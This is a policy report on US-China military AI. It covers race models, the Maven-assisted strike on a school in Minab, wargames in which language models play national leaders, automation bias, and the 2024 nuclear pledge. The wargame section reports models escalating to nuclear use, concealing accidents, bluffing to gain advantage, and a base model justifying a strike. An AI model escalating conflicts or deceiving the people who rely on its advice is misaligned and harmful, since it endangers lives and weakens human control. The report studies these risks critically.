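Armstrong and colleagues also found that information about capabilities can make a race more dangerous. The table gives results from their formulas for two teams, where µ is the highest capability a team can have. When µ is 2, capability can matter up to twice as much as skimping on safety, and when µ is 0.5, it can matter at most half as much.

| What the teams know | Risk of disaster at µ = 2 and e = 1 | Risk of disaster at µ = 0.5 and e = 0.5 |
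|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability, not even their own | 0% | 50% |
| Only their own | 33% | 78% |
| Both capabilities | 42% | 67% |

In both columns, risk is lowest when teams know neither their own capability nor their rivals'. A team that doesn't know where it stands can't tell whether a small cut in safety would win the race, so it has less reason to make one. A leader that can see a rival close behind knows exactly how much safety it has to give up to stay ahead. Which of the other two cases is riskier varies. When both skill and enmity are low, teams that know their rivals' capabilities as well as their own run less risk than teams that know only their own.

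The result concerns how capable each side is, so it doesn't give the US and China a reason to share less about other matters. They can discuss accidents, or what would count as an attack, without revealing their capabilities. Secrecy also makes it harder to build trust, as Armstrong and colleagues acknowledge, and trust helps lower enmity.

A newer model reaches the opposite conclusion. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) summarises work by Fudenberg and Koh in which two firms choose how fast to advance while sharing the risk of a disaster. There, hidden capabilities make it harder for the firms to hold back. The results probably differ because teams in the 2013 model set their safety once and can't respond to each other afterwards. Two rivals trying to keep to a slower pace over many years each need some way to see that the other is doing so.

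### What the race model leaves out

Armstrong and colleagues' model is deliberately simple, and some of its simplifications matter a great deal for military AI. Only the winner can cause a disaster in the model, so the loser's carelessness makes no difference. But the US and China will both field AI, and an accident on either side could start a war.

A disaster also leaves every team with a payoff of 0. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021) notes that this assumes a disaster affects all teams equally. That may be true of a superintelligence nobody can control, but if a faulty American system fires on an American ship, the US suffers far more than China.

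A country that falls behind in military AI may be able to catch up, because armed forces field many AI systems and keep replacing them. Brookings' *China is running multiple AI races* describes Chinese developers as competing in areas other than building the best model, partly because of limits on their industry and partly because of Beijing's priorities. A country could therefore build the best model and still have the weaker force.

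In the model, safety only slows a team down, but in a real army it also helps, because soldiers avoid equipment they don't trust. Brose told Douthat that operators will not use unpredictable autonomous systems, and that Anduril has about 330,000 acres of test sites where it breaks its own products. A force that skipped such testing could therefore fall behind.

The number of teams can also change the answer. Treating the US and China as two teams ignores the rivalry between American companies. When the teams know each other's capabilities and both µ and e are 1, the risk of disaster is 67% with two teams and 83% with five. If that carries over to real companies, the US could remove some of the danger by getting its own developers to agree on safety, without waiting for China.

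### Whether a race to superintelligence defeats itself

Katzke and Futerman assume for the sake of argument that superintelligence would give its first owner a decisive military advantage and that governments know this. They argue that these assumptions would make racing a terrible idea. A system that could defeat any army would be catastrophic if its makers lost control of it. Its advantage would be decisive only if AI improved very abruptly, since otherwise rivals could keep up. Abrupt improvement would also leave the least time to learn how to control the system. Even if the US kept control, the few people in charge of the system would have as great an advantage over the rest of the country as over China, so they could stage a coup.

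They conclude that each country would prefer to hold back if it expected the other to do the same. They call this a trust dilemma, and it has the same structure as Jervis's Stag Hunt. The payoffs in their example look like this:

| | China holds back | China races |
|---|---|---|
| **US holds back** | 10 each | US 0, China 2 |
| **US races** | US 2, China 0 | 1 each |

If p is the chance that China will hold back, holding back is worth 10p to the US, and racing is worth 2p + (1 − p), or 1 + p. Holding back is therefore better for the US if p is greater than 1/9, or about 11%. This is why Katzke and Futerman think inspections would not have to be perfect.

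The conclusion depends heavily on the payoff of 2 for a country that races alone. If that payoff were 9, the US would need to be more than 50% sure that China would hold back before doing so itself. If it were 12, racing would be better whatever China did, and the game would be a Prisoner's Dilemma. People who favour racing generally think the US could control its own superintelligence, so they would put the number much higher than 2. Nobody knows what it is, but working through the risks of losing control and of a coup is a good way to argue about it.

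Katzke and Futerman also give an example in which a state would rationally build superintelligence. The US thinks there is a 10% chance of losing control if it builds superintelligence, and a 20% chance that China will build it if the US doesn't. It regards the two outcomes as equally disastrous, so it goes ahead. For the US to hold back, an agreement would have to bring the chance of China building it below 10%. Katzke and Futerman think this is feasible because such a project would need huge data centres, which satellites can see. They accept that it would become harder if developers could spread the work over many sites.

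*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) raises a more basic objection. If both countries would suffer equally from a catastrophe, the risk cancels out of each one's decision, and both race as though it did not exist. Suppose China is certain to build superintelligence, and there is a 50% chance of catastrophe whichever country gets there first. The US faces that 50% whether it races or not. Racing can only affect who wins if there is no catastrophe, so the US races, and it would do the same if the risk were 90%.

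The objection is correct if China will build superintelligence anyway, but not if American restraint makes Chinese restraint more likely, because holding back would then reduce the risk. Models that allow for this influence can reach a different result. Fudenberg and Koh found that a high enough risk rules out endless racing, and *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) argues that self-interest could lead countries to a moratorium on superintelligence.

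The evidence on China makes the objection weaker than it would be against a rival committed to racing. Rendall and colleagues think China does not yet appear bent on racing to superintelligence. Brookings reports that Chinese policymakers want to use AI in factories, hospitals and government offices, not to build artificial general intelligence. An all-out American project might give them a reason to change their goal.

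None of this shows that the US should stop developing ordinary military AI. Katzke and Futerman expect arms control for AI in general to fail, because inspectors would struggle to tell military uses from civilian ones. They say the US can try to keep a general technological advantage over China without racing to superintelligence.

### Whether a large lead invites sabotage

In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang argued that a country close to dominating the world through AI should expect its rivals to sabotage the project, and that fear of sabotage could deter countries from trying. Wang, who ran the data company Scale AI at the time, had taken out a full-page newspaper advertisement in January 2025 telling President Trump that "America Must Win the AI War", according to Transformer. The two positions are compatible, because a country can want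 the best AI industry without seeking a monopoly on superintelligence.

Katzke and Futerman argue that if superintelligence threatened China's ability to retaliate with nuclear weapons, as some in China already fear American AI will, China would have to act before the US finished the project. It might launch a cyberattack or bomb data centres and chip factories. In a war game they cite, countries that were losing such a race regularly went to war. Katzke and Futerman also argue that if China can steal American research, it will keep up and the race will gain the US little, but if it can't, it may attack.

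This complicates the case for a large lead, because a lead big enough to make the US careful might also make China desperate enough to attack. In the 2013 model, a laggard can respond only by cutting its own safety precautions, which doesn't threaten a leader that is far enough ahead. A real laggard can also attack, and the further behind it is, the less it has to lose by attacking.

One reply is that China would be deterred, because bombing data centres in the US could start the nuclear war it was trying to avoid. Katzke and Futerman answer that Beijing might expect a limited attack to stay limited. The political scientist James Fearon, whose work Rendall and colleagues discuss, thinks that countermeasures could protect submarines and mobile missile launchers even against a superintelligence. If so, China could still retaliate and would have much less reason to attack. But Rendall and colleagues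 point out that even an unjustified fear of a first strike could make a government quick to attack in a crisis.

An attacker would also have to know how close its rival was to success. American analysts could not count Soviet missiles accurately in 1960, and progress in AI is harder to measure. China might attack a project that was still years from success, or wait until it was too late. This makes sabotage a less reliable deterrent than nuclear retaliation, because a country can retaliate after an attack without having predicted it.

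Theft and quiet cyberattacks are much more likely than bombing, because a government can deny them and stop before they lead to war. Rendall and colleagues describe a different danger with these attacks, which is that a country may enter a confrontation without knowing that a rival has already got into its systems. Its leaders might go to war because they trusted a targeting network that the enemy could switch off.

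## Military AI in use and in tests: the war on Iran and simulated crises

Evidence about the risks of fast adoption comes from the war on Iran and from experiments. In the war, which began on 28 February 2026, US forces used an AI system called Maven to choose targets, and on the first day they struck a school. The Pentagon has kept most of the evidence to itself. Researchers have also had language models play national leaders in a crisis. These experiments are open to inspection, but nothing was at stake in them, whereas people died in Iran.

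### How Maven gets from an image to a target

Maven Smart System is made by Palantir, an American data company. It grew out of Project Maven, which the Pentagon began in 2017 so that software could search drone video for things worth a closer look. In 2024 Rivera, Mukobi and colleagues (2024), in *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making*, called that project the department's most prominent AI tool. Commands use such systems differently and some details are secret, but the usual sequence looks like this:

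| Step | What the software does | What people do |
|---|---|---|
| Collect | Brings satellite images, drone video, radar tracks and intercepted signals together | Decide where to point the sensors |
| Detect | Marks objects that look like launchers, vehicles or ships | Check doubtful cases |
| Identify | Compares the object or building with intelligence records | Write and update those records |
| Propose | Ranks possible targets | Put a target forward |
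| Match | Suggests aircraft or missiles within range | Choose the weapon |
| Approve | Shows the location, the images and the expected damage | Check the target and the law, then approve or refuse |
| Assess | Compares images from before and after the strike | Decide whether to strike again |

When the target is a building, the records usually matter more than detection, though detection gets most of the attention. A satellite can show a roof and a yard, but an analyst has to find out and record whether the people inside are sailors or children. If the record is wrong, every later step, including the approval, relies on that error unless the officer who approves the strike checks another source.

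Maven helped US forces strike more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours of the war, according to Newsweek's *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (2026). That is an average of one every 86 seconds. Emelia Probasco of CSET found in *Building the Tech Coalition* (2024) that an Army corps using Maven needed about 20 people to match a targeting cell that had about 2,000 people during the 2003 invasion of Iraq.

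Officers work in parallel, and armed forces choose many of the targets for the first day of a war long before it starts, so a rate of one strike every 86 seconds does not mean that each target got only 86 seconds of thought. An extra hour of one analyst's time on each of 1,000 targets would take 1,000 hours, or one eight-hour shift for 125 people. A force that can carry out 1,000 strikes in a day can staff that shift, so the tempo alone does not explain a failure to check targets.

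### The school in Minab

Two Tomahawk cruise missiles hit the Shajarah Tayyebeh elementary school and its grounds in Minab, in southern Iran, on the morning of 28 February. Erfan (2026), in *Pentagon Blames AI for Strike on Iranian School That Killed 123 Children*, put the dead at more than 150, including at least 123 children. Turse (2026), in *Pentagon Report*, gave a figure of at least 175 in March. According to EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike*, a United Nations mission later counted 157 dead and cited grounds to believe the strike was a war crime.

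Strong evidence indicates that the missiles were American. Within two weeks of the strike, Turse wrote that a Pentagon report had reached that conclusion and called the strike a "targeting error". Neither Iran nor Israel is known to have Tomahawks. But President Trump said in June that he had seen nothing to make him believe the missile was American. The US military had still not officially accepted responsibility when The Yeshiva World's *TARGETING OVERHAUL* reported on changes to the military's procedures.

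The causes are less certain, because nearly everything known about them comes from unnamed officials who spoke to Bloomberg. In June they said that US intelligence had listed the site as a naval facility of Iran's Revolutionary Guard. An analyst noticed that it had become a school, they said, but recorded this in a digital tool that did not connect to the official database from which the military picks targets, as Шафирко (2026) recounted for Russian state media in *Bloomberg узнало об ошибках США перед ударом по школе в Иране*. E. Pluribus Unum (2026), in *Probe Reveals Reason for US Bombing of Iranian Girls School*, a forum repost of another Russian outlet's summary, dates the note to 2019, which would have given the US seven years to correct the record.

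In September, Bloomberg's sources cited flawed intelligence, old satellite images, staffing cuts and too much reliance on AI. The cuts had reached the office meant to protect civilians, Erfan wrote, and Maven was doing work that used to take human analysts hours. Bloomberg also reported that Maven had recommended the school as a target.

Erfan's headline overstates this evidence. Officials who took part in an unreleased review named AI as one of several causes, which is not the same as the Pentagon blaming AI. Newsweek's list of causes includes ignored warnings, but if the analyst's note never left a disconnected tool, the commanders could not have ignored it, because they never saw it. Someone did leave the tool disconnected, though, and Bloomberg's sources said that at least two databases had this problem.

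Palantir says there is no evidence that its software was at fault, according to Outlook India's *Outdated Intelligence, Stale Imagery* (2026). This could be true in the narrow sense that Maven worked as intended when it proposed the site, if the government's database listed it as a "naval facility". But a good targeting system should also warn its users when a record is years old or doesn't match recent images. Nobody has said publicly whether Maven gave such a warning on 28 February, or whether anyone would have had to read it.

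Maven was reportedly running Anthropic's Claude at the time. Dario Amodei said in June that a human makes the final decision and that he did not know what part, if any, Claude had played in the strike (The Next Web's *Anthropic's CEO says he doesn't know if Claude was used*, 2026).

The Pentagon could settle much of this by releasing the findings of its investigation. It opened the investigation in March and interviewed service members involved in the strike, but delayed a related review of the intelligence, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Pentagon delayed intelligence review into Iran school strike*, which drew on CNN. Bloomberg's sources said investigators finished in April. Newsweek reported that the Pentagon had not released the findings by 26 November. Old intelligence probably led to the strike, and Maven probably handled the target, but it is not yet possible to say whether people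 working without Maven would have caught the mistake.

### Whether human targeting would have been better

People have made nearly the same mistake without AI. In May 1999 an American bomber hit the Chinese embassy in Belgrade and killed three Chinese journalists. The CIA had been looking for a Yugoslav arms agency and picked the wrong building. The databases that should have flagged the embassy still had its old address. An intelligence officer doubted the target and told colleagues, but the strike went ahead.

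Belgrade is the best evidence that slower, human targeting is not safe. Defenders of Maven can also argue that speed saves lives. A mobile missile launcher may be in the open for only a few minutes, and if it fires before it is hit, people die. A faster campaign may also end a war sooner. And software could be better than people at noticing discrepancies between two databases, since it can compare every record every night. Central Command, which ran the war, reached this conclusion. After Minab, it tightened its targeting procedures and expanded its use of AI to check intelligence, according to The Yeshiva World.

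Minab gives some support to the argument that armed forces can fix AI's problems as they go, since the military did find a fault and act on it. But it found the fault, a disconnected database, only after more than 120 children had died, and an ordinary peacetime audit could have found it.

The argument from speed is weaker for this target because a school, unlike a launcher, can't be moved. Waiting a day to look at a new satellite image would have done the US little harm, even if the building had been a naval facility. A force could use Maven at full speed against launchers and still require a fresh look at every building.

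Whether faster targeting kills more civilians overall depends on how commanders use the extra speed. In a hypothetical example, a slow process strikes 100 targets a day and gets one in 200 wrong, while a fast one strikes 1,000 a day and gets one in 500 wrong. The fast process is more accurate, but it makes two mistakes a day instead of one every two days. If the war requires 5,000 strikes, the fast process makes 10 mistakes in total and the slow one makes 25. But if commanders strike more targets because the software keeps generating them, that advantage shrinks, and at 12,500 strikes the fast process also makes 25 mistakes.

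Nobody outside the military can say which of these cases Iran resembles. A single terrible strike shows that the system can fail, but it isn't enough to estimate how often. The monitoring group Airwars tracked about 300 incidents of civilian harm in Iran, but its head told Bloomberg that it was hard to tell American strikes from Israeli ones.

The war is also a poor test of the idea that AI will decide who wins, because the US had much stronger air and naval forces than Iran even without Maven. Maven probably helped a great deal in striking 1,000 targets in a day, but China could jam the links, shoot down the drones and feed the software false data on a scale that Iran could not.

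### Language models as national leaders

The Pentagon's Agent Network project is meant to go beyond choosing targets and cover whole campaigns, and language models can already draft options for a commander or a president. A bad option at that level could start or widen a war. No government wants to test these models in a real crisis, so researchers have used war games.

Rivera and colleagues ran an early set of simulated crises. In each game, the same language model played eight fictional nations that interacted for 14 turns, each representing a day. On every turn, a nation could choose among 27 actions, from trade talks to a nuclear strike. The researchers tested five models in three scenarios: a neutral start, an invasion and a cyberattack. They ran each combination ten times, for 150 games in all, and scored the actions from −2 for de-escalation to 60 for nuclear use.

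Escalation rose at the start with every model and did not fall significantly with any of them over the 14 days. In the neutral scenario, GPT-3.5's average escalation score rose from about 10 to 26. In some games, escalation changed sharply in a single turn, and the researchers found no pattern that predicted these changes. Nuclear strikes were rare. GPT-4 and Claude 2 never ordered one, and in the neutral scenario nuclear strikes made up about 0.2% of the actions of GPT-3.5 and Llama 2.

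The exception was GPT-4-Base, a version without the training that makes a model follow instructions and avoid harm. About 7% of its actions were nuclear strikes, and the written justification for one was "We have it! Let's use it." No company sells such a model as a finished product, but the contrast with ordinary GPT-4 shows how much the training matters. Rivera and colleagues warned that users can often undo that training.

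These models are now very old, and the study's design pushed them towards conflict. The researchers gave some nations the goal of changing the world order. Most de-escalating actions could lower the score by only 2 points, while one violent act raised it by 28. The study is good evidence that language models could escalate in 2023, but it is not good evidence of how a current model would behave.

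### Comparing models with human experts

Models that escalate are worrying mainly if people would do better. *Human vs. Machine* (Lamparth, Corso and colleagues, 2024) compared the two in a wargame with 214 national security experts in 48 teams. The teams advised an American president in a fictional crisis near the Taiwan Strait, where a US carrier group faced a crowd of Chinese militia boats. On the first move, they set rules for a new AI weapon. On the second, they learned that the weapon had misfired and killed Chinese crew members, and they had to plan a response. GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and GPT-4o then played the same game by simulating teams of experts.

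GPT-3.5 chose 16 of the 21 possible actions about as often as the experts did. GPT-4 matched the experts on 10 actions and GPT-4o on 9, so by this count the newer models were less like the experts. GPT-4 and GPT-4o were more likely than people to let the AI weapon pick targets automatically. But all three models were also more likely than people to hold fire unless fired upon, so they were not simply more aggressive.

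The experts were not very peaceful themselves. Among teams that had acted aggressively on the first move, 94% did so again on the second. Where they differed more from the models was after a calmer start:

| Players | Chance of aggressive action on move two after de-escalation on move one |
|---|---|
| Human experts | 65% |
| GPT-4 | 73% |
| GPT-3.5 | 85% |
| GPT-4o | 86% |

The margins of error are wide, about 15 points either way for the experts, so the difference between them and GPT-4 could be chance.

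Two odder results are more relevant to whether to trust such models. Telling the models that every team member was a strict pacifist, rather than an aggressive sociopath, made no significant difference to what the team did. And GPT-3.5 fired on Chinese vessels more often when the briefing included the president's priorities than when it left them out, even though one of those priorities was to avoid escalating the crisis.

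### Payne's nuclear crises

Kenneth Payne of King's College London used much newer models. In Payne (2026), *AI Arms and Influence*, GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash played the leaders of two nuclear powers. Each model played six games against each of the other two and one against itself, for a total of 21 games and 329 turns. On each turn, both sides first assessed the situation and predicted the opponent's move. Each side then announced an action and separately chose one, so it could bluff. The options ranged from surrender to all-out nuclear war.

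At least one side used tactical nuclear weapons, the smaller kind meant for the battlefield, in 95% of the games. The only exception was a game GPT-5.2 played against itself, in which neither side went past nuclear signalling in 40 turns.

| Model | Games in which it used tactical nuclear weapons | Games in which it reached the level of strategic nuclear threats | Games in which it reached all-out nuclear war |
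|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 86% | 64% | 0% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 79% | 29% | 7% |
| GPT-5.2 | 64% | 36% | 14% |

GPT-5.2 never chose all-out war, despite its figure in the last column. Payne had built in accidents that occasionally replaced a player's move with a more violent one. GPT-5.2 reached all-out war twice, both times because an accident pushed an already extreme move to the top of the scale. In one of these games, it had ordered several tactical strikes that it described as "strictly limited to military targets". Gemini chose all-out war once.

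GPT-5.2's behaviour changed most when games had a deadline. In games without one, it used tactical nuclear weapons 17% of the time and lost every game against other models. In games with a deadline, it used them every time and won six of eight. A tester who had seen only the games without a deadline would have called it the safest of the three models. Payne notes that the deadline games also had different scenarios, so the deadline may not fully explain the change.

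Eight of the options were concessions, ranging from a minimal one to complete surrender, and no model took any of them in roughly 650 choices. Opponents de-escalated after only a quarter of nuclear threats and strikes.

The accidents in Payne's games are the part most relevant to talks between Washington and Beijing. Only the player who had the accident knew it was one, while the opponent saw an attack. In several games, the player who knew kept quiet and tried to gain an advantage from looking reckless. A line for reporting accidents would let an honest government explain itself, but its rival would still have to decide whether to believe the explanation.

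### Why the results differ so much

*The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, August 2026), a larger study, found a rate of nuclear use far below that 95%. It gave eight American and Chinese models 151 scenarios written by experts in international relations, about half of them crises. Varying the countries and wording produced 9,514 questions, and each model answered each question five times. In the crisis scenarios, every model chose to use nuclear weapons less than 2% of the time, but they threatened to use them 8% to 22% of the time, depending on the model.

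GPT-5.2 took part in both studies, so the model alone can't explain the gap. The number of decisions explains some of it. Payne's games averaged about 31 decisions, counting both sides. If each decision had carried an independent 2% chance of nuclear use, nuclear weapons would have been used in about 47% of the games, half the rate Payne found. The rest of the gap probably comes from the setting. Jensen and colleagues asked for one recommendation from a short list, while Payne's players had an opponent, a history of threats and a game to win, and in some scenarios they were told that the opportunity might not come again.

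A real crisis has features of both. Leaders face a series of decisions and an opponent who hits back, as in Payne's games. But they also know that millions of people could die, while no lives were at stake in the games. No people played Payne's game, so nobody knows how often human players would have used nuclear weapons in it. People also do things in a board game that they would never do in office, so even results from human players might not show how leaders would act.

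The most useful finding from Jensen and colleagues for a military staff is that models often answer the same crisis question differently when asked again. A model gave the same answer all five times to only 43% of the questions. For 24%, it recommended a nuclear threat or strike in some runs and something milder in others; for DeepSeek's model, the figure was 42%. An officer who asked only once would get a confident answer and no hint that the next might be the opposite. Asking the same question many times is an easy precaution, but it detects only inconsistency. Gemini, for example, was the most consistent model in the crisis scenarios and also chose nuclear use most often.

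Small changes to a question matter too. Averaged over all the models, the rate of nuclear threats and strikes was 31% when the country asking for advice was North Korea and 10% when it was the United States. This may partly reflect what the countries say about their own weapons. A difference due to language is harder to defend. *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?* (2026) put nine models in the last round of a game in which only their side had nuclear weapons, and changed only the language. According to a summary by Jensen and colleagues, some models recommended a strike far less often when they reasoned in Japanese than in English. The rates themselves mean little, because the game ruled out retaliation and made a launch an instant win, but a sound strategic judgement should not depend on the language used.

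League and Dawson (2026), in *Where Does AI Escalation Come From?*, ran their own war game between two AI-played nuclear powers in a border dispute, and argue that nobody yet knows why models escalate. Rivera and colleagues suspected the training texts, since scholars of international relations write more about how wars escalate than about how they calm down. The rules of the games could also be a cause. If the problem comes from training, a military would have to retrain or replace the model, whereas better instructions might be enough if it comes from how people pose the problem.

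No military is known to let a language model decide whether to go to war or use nuclear weapons. Jensen and colleagues note that seven of the nine nuclear-armed states, all but Israel and North Korea, have said in some form that people will stay in control of nuclear decisions. So we can't use the experiments to estimate how likely a machine is to start a war. They are more useful as a warning about the advice a model might give, and the harm from bad advice depends on how people respond to it.

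### Automation bias and human control

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's suggestion even when there is good reason not to. The psychologists Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick measured it in *Does Automation Bias Decision-Making?* (1999). Students did a simulated flying task while watching gauges that were always right. Some also had a computer aid that was usually right. When the aid did not flag a problem, the students who had it missed the problem about 40% of the time, while students with only the gauges missed almost none. When the aid recommended the wrong action, students followed it about two thirds of the time, although the gauges showed that it was wrong.

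If officers were as trusting as those students, they would approve about seven of every ten wrong targets Maven proposed. Officers have more training and more reason to care, so they may approve far fewer. But training does not remove the problem. In 2003, American Patriot missile crews shot down a British and an American jet over Iraq, killing three airmen, after their equipment wrongly identified the jets as threats.

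Knowing a little about AI may even make overtrust worse. In Michael Horowitz and Lauren Kahn's study *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (2024), 9,000 adults in nine countries tried to tell friendly aircraft from enemy ones with advice from a person or an AI. People who knew almost nothing about AI tended to distrust it slightly. Those who knew a little were the most likely to trust it too much, and the effect levelled off among those who knew a lot. Many of the Pentagon staff who have recently started using GenAI.mil probably know a little about AI.

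The experts in Lamparth and colleagues' war game showed a related weakness. The researchers told teams different things about whether the new AI weapon was highly accurate and whether the crew had trained well or poorly with it, but neither detail had a detectable effect on the teams' recommendations. With only 48 teams, the study could have missed a small effect. Still, one would hope that national security experts would set much tighter rules for an unreliable weapon.

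David Petraeus, a retired general who led Central Command and the CIA, said in October that he believed a human had made the final decision to strike the school in Minab, EconoTimes reported. He may well be right, since American procedures call for a human decision. If so, the strike met the most common definition of human control, and many similar strikes would also meet it under the agreement on human involvement that Bessent described in November. In Livingstone (2026), *Deadly Iran school strike casts shadow over Pentagon's AI targeting push*, a Ukrainian drone developer calls this a familiar danger of semi-autonomous warfare.

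Human approval is a meaningful check only if officers can refuse. To do so, they need time to look and evidence that did not come from the machine. In Minab, one person with a recent photograph or the analyst's note would have been more useful than several officers reading the same database, who would all have seen the words "naval facility". Officers also need to know that refusing will not count against them, which is harder in a department that ranks its AI projects by speed. The Pentagon could learn a lot by counting how often its officers reject Maven's proposals, because a rate near zero would mean that either Maven is extraordinarily good or nobody is really checking.

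In a nuclear crisis, leaders would have less time and much more to read. Slovic and Lin (2026) argue in *AI doesn't need 'superintelligence' or evil intent to start a nuclear war* that AI could overwhelm leaders with information and amplify their blind spots while speeding up escalation. A president with ten minutes to decide cannot examine the raw radar data behind a warning and will have to rely on a summary. If an AI model wrote the summary, he will see only what the model included, even if a rule says that only he can order a launch.

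Central Command's response to Minab, using more AI to check the intelligence, could make human approval better or worse. It would help if the software searched sources outside the official database, such as the tool that held the analyst's note. But an officer with doubts would then have to overrule two systems instead of one, and few would.

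## The Geneva talks and the nuclear pledge of 2024

In November 2024 Joe Biden and Xi Jinping affirmed that people must keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. Their statement was the main result of the first official attempt by the US and China to talk about AI. The events of 2024 partly supported both the critics of such talks, who expect Beijing to use them to win concessions, above all on chips, and the supporters, who expect the two governments to find dangers that both want to avoid.

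### From Woodside to Geneva

Biden and Xi agreed to set up government talks on AI when they met in Woodside, California, on 15 November 2023. According to the American summary of the meeting (American Presidency Project), the talks were meant to address the risks of advanced AI and improve its safety. The Carnegie Endowment (2023) called the result "modest" and found the Chinese statement vaguer than the American one. Neither government explained what the talks would cover.

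The US and Chinese delegations met once, in Geneva on 14 May 2024, and expected different conversations. According to *Trump and Xi Should Tackle a Previously Impossible AI Conversation* (Singer, 2026), the Americans brought technical experts to discuss the most extreme risks in detail, while the Chinese brought foreign policy experts who wanted the US to lift its export controls on chips.

The official attendee lists make the contrast less sharp. Yang Tao, the diplomat in charge of relations with North America, led China's delegation, but it also included officials from the ministries of science and industry and from the internet regulator. Tarun Chhabra of the White House and Seth Center of the State Department, who both worked on technology policy, led the American delegation. Chhabra was also one of the people behind the chip controls of October 2022, so a Chinese diplomat who objected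 to them could complain directly to someone responsible.

Both sides complained. The Americans raised the misuse of AI, "including by the PRC" (the People's Republic of China), according to the White House's *Statement from NSC Spokesperson Adrienne Watson on the U.S.-PRC Talks* (2024). The Chinese expressed a "stern stance" on American restrictions, according to Geopolitechs' translation of their account. They also wanted the United Nations to lead on AI rules, which PBS's *In first AI dialogue, US cites misuse of AI by China* noted could sideline the US. The delegations issued no joint statement, which China-US Focus' *China and the United States Begin Official AI Dialogue* (2024) described as unsurprising.

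Sending better-suited delegates to Geneva might not have been enough. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* (2026) argues that neither government has a single body that can test models and has authority over national security and diplomacy. Officials who understand the technology therefore often lack the power to make commitments for their government.

*How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* (MacCarthy and Schonander, 2026) describes Geneva as a meeting about military AI, but neither government mentioned military uses in its account or listed anyone from its defence ministry. The PLA's absence is not a clear sign that Beijing wasn't serious, since the Pentagon was absent too.

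### A year of negotiation over one sentence

The idea of a nuclear pledge was older than the Geneva talks. In ChinaTalk's *Nukes and AI*, the former official Chris McGuire recalls suggesting in mid-2021 that the US rule out using AI for nuclear decisions. Pentagon officials thought the suggestion was weird because they couldn't see why anyone would use AI that way. The US nevertheless adopted a version of the idea in its 2022 Nuclear Posture Review, and Britain and France followed. American and Chinese experts in the unofficial talks that began in 2019 had also agreed on the principle, according to Brookings' *How Will Artificial Intelligence Impact Security Relations* (2025).

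The Chinese government took more than a year to agree to the pledge, according to *China and America must get serious about AI Risk* (Sullivan, 2026). Sullivan, who was Biden's national security adviser at the time, gives two reasons for Beijing's resistance: Chinese officials are inherently sceptical of American proposals to reduce risk, and a separate statement with Washington would show a difference between Beijing and Moscow, which had opposed similar wording in multilateral bodies.

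On 16 November 2024, meeting in Lima, Peru, Biden and Xi declared that there must be "human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons". The phrase appears in both the White House's *Readout of President Joe Biden's Meeting with President Xi Jinping* (2024) and the Chinese government's English text. The American version adds that the leaders stressed the need to develop military AI "in a prudent and responsible manner".

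Pekingnology's *Chinese, U.S. readouts of Xi-Biden meeting in Lima* shows that China's main summary left out that second point. The summary also put the nuclear sentence at the end of its main text, which the Lowy Institute's *Reading between the lines* describes as a possible sign of reluctance. But the omission may mean little, because a spokesperson included both points the next day in the Chinese Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *An Overview of the Meeting Between Chinese and US Presidents in Lima* (2024).

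It is unclear why Beijing changed its mind. A reporter in Lima pointed out that China had recently refused to sign a multilateral text with a similar principle. Sullivan replied that the two countries did not have this agreement at Woodside but had it now, and he left reporters "to fill in the gaps", according to the White House's *On-the-Record Press Gaggle by APNSA Jake Sullivan* (2024). China did not get relief from chip controls in return. Xi objected to the controls at the Lima meeting, and Biden defended them. This is evidence against the view that Beijing will discuss AI safety only in exchange for chips, though the pledge required very little of China.

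### What Biden and Xi left out

The statement Biden and Xi made in Lima covers one decision and doesn't mention the steps before or after it. The 2022 American policy was broader. It committed the United States to keeping people involved in every step critical to "informing and executing" a president's decision to start or end the use of nuclear weapons. Those steps include the warnings and advice a president receives beforehand and what happens after an order.

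| Stage | What AI might do | Does the Lima statement cover it? |
|---|---|---|
| Early warning | Judge whether sensor data show an attack | No |
| Decision support | Rank the options a leader sees | No |
| Decision | Choose to use nuclear weapons | Yes |
| Execution | Pick targets after a leader gives a general order | Unclear |
| Conventional and cyber operations | Attack the rival's nuclear forces or command network | No |

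Few experts want to ban AI from the first two stages. McGuire thinks it will greatly improve early warning. Pranay Vaddi, who handled arms control at the White House under Biden, said on the same programme that faster detection could give a president more time to decide. These are good reasons to leave AI in the warning system, but acting on its warnings may still be dangerous.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that warning software catches every real attack but also gives a false alarm on one day in 10,000. In peacetime, when the daily chance of an attack is perhaps one in a million, about 99 alarms in 100 will be false. In a crisis that raises the daily chance to one in 1,000, about nine alarms in ten will be real. The software is equally accurate in both cases, so the chance that an alarm is real depends on how likely the rival already was to attack. A president who knows only the software's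 error rate could start a war by mistake without breaking the Lima pledge.

Execution is harder to classify. Vaddi described a future in which a president approves a plan to destroy China's nuclear forces, and autonomous systems already in the region then find and hit the targets. A person would have approved the plan but not each strike. The US has no such autonomy in its nuclear delivery systems today.

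Conventional weapons can also start a nuclear crisis. Kimball (2026), in *AI and the Nuclear Balance of Terror*, warns that autonomous weapons might attack sites linked to nuclear forces and provoke nuclear retaliation. The American and Chinese experts in AsiaOne's *US, China security experts propose nuclear-style safeguards for AI risks* (2026) worry about an AI system that interferes with a nuclear command network. Leaders might have only minutes to work out whether the other government had ordered the interference. In both cases people would still decide whether to use nuclear weapons, but under conditions that AI had created.

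Biden and Xi provided no way to check compliance either, and it would be hard to devise one. Analysts can count missile silos in satellite images, but the images don't show whether an officer examined a warning before passing it on. Sullivan accepts that counting algorithms is much harder than counting warheads. Kimball proposes that military officials report regularly on the AI they use in nuclear operations, with independent audits. China is unlikely to accept auditors in its nuclear command, and the US probably wouldn't either. More modestly, each side could explain what it means by human control, including how many people must confirm an alert and what evidence they see.

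### Sullivan's reading and the sceptics'

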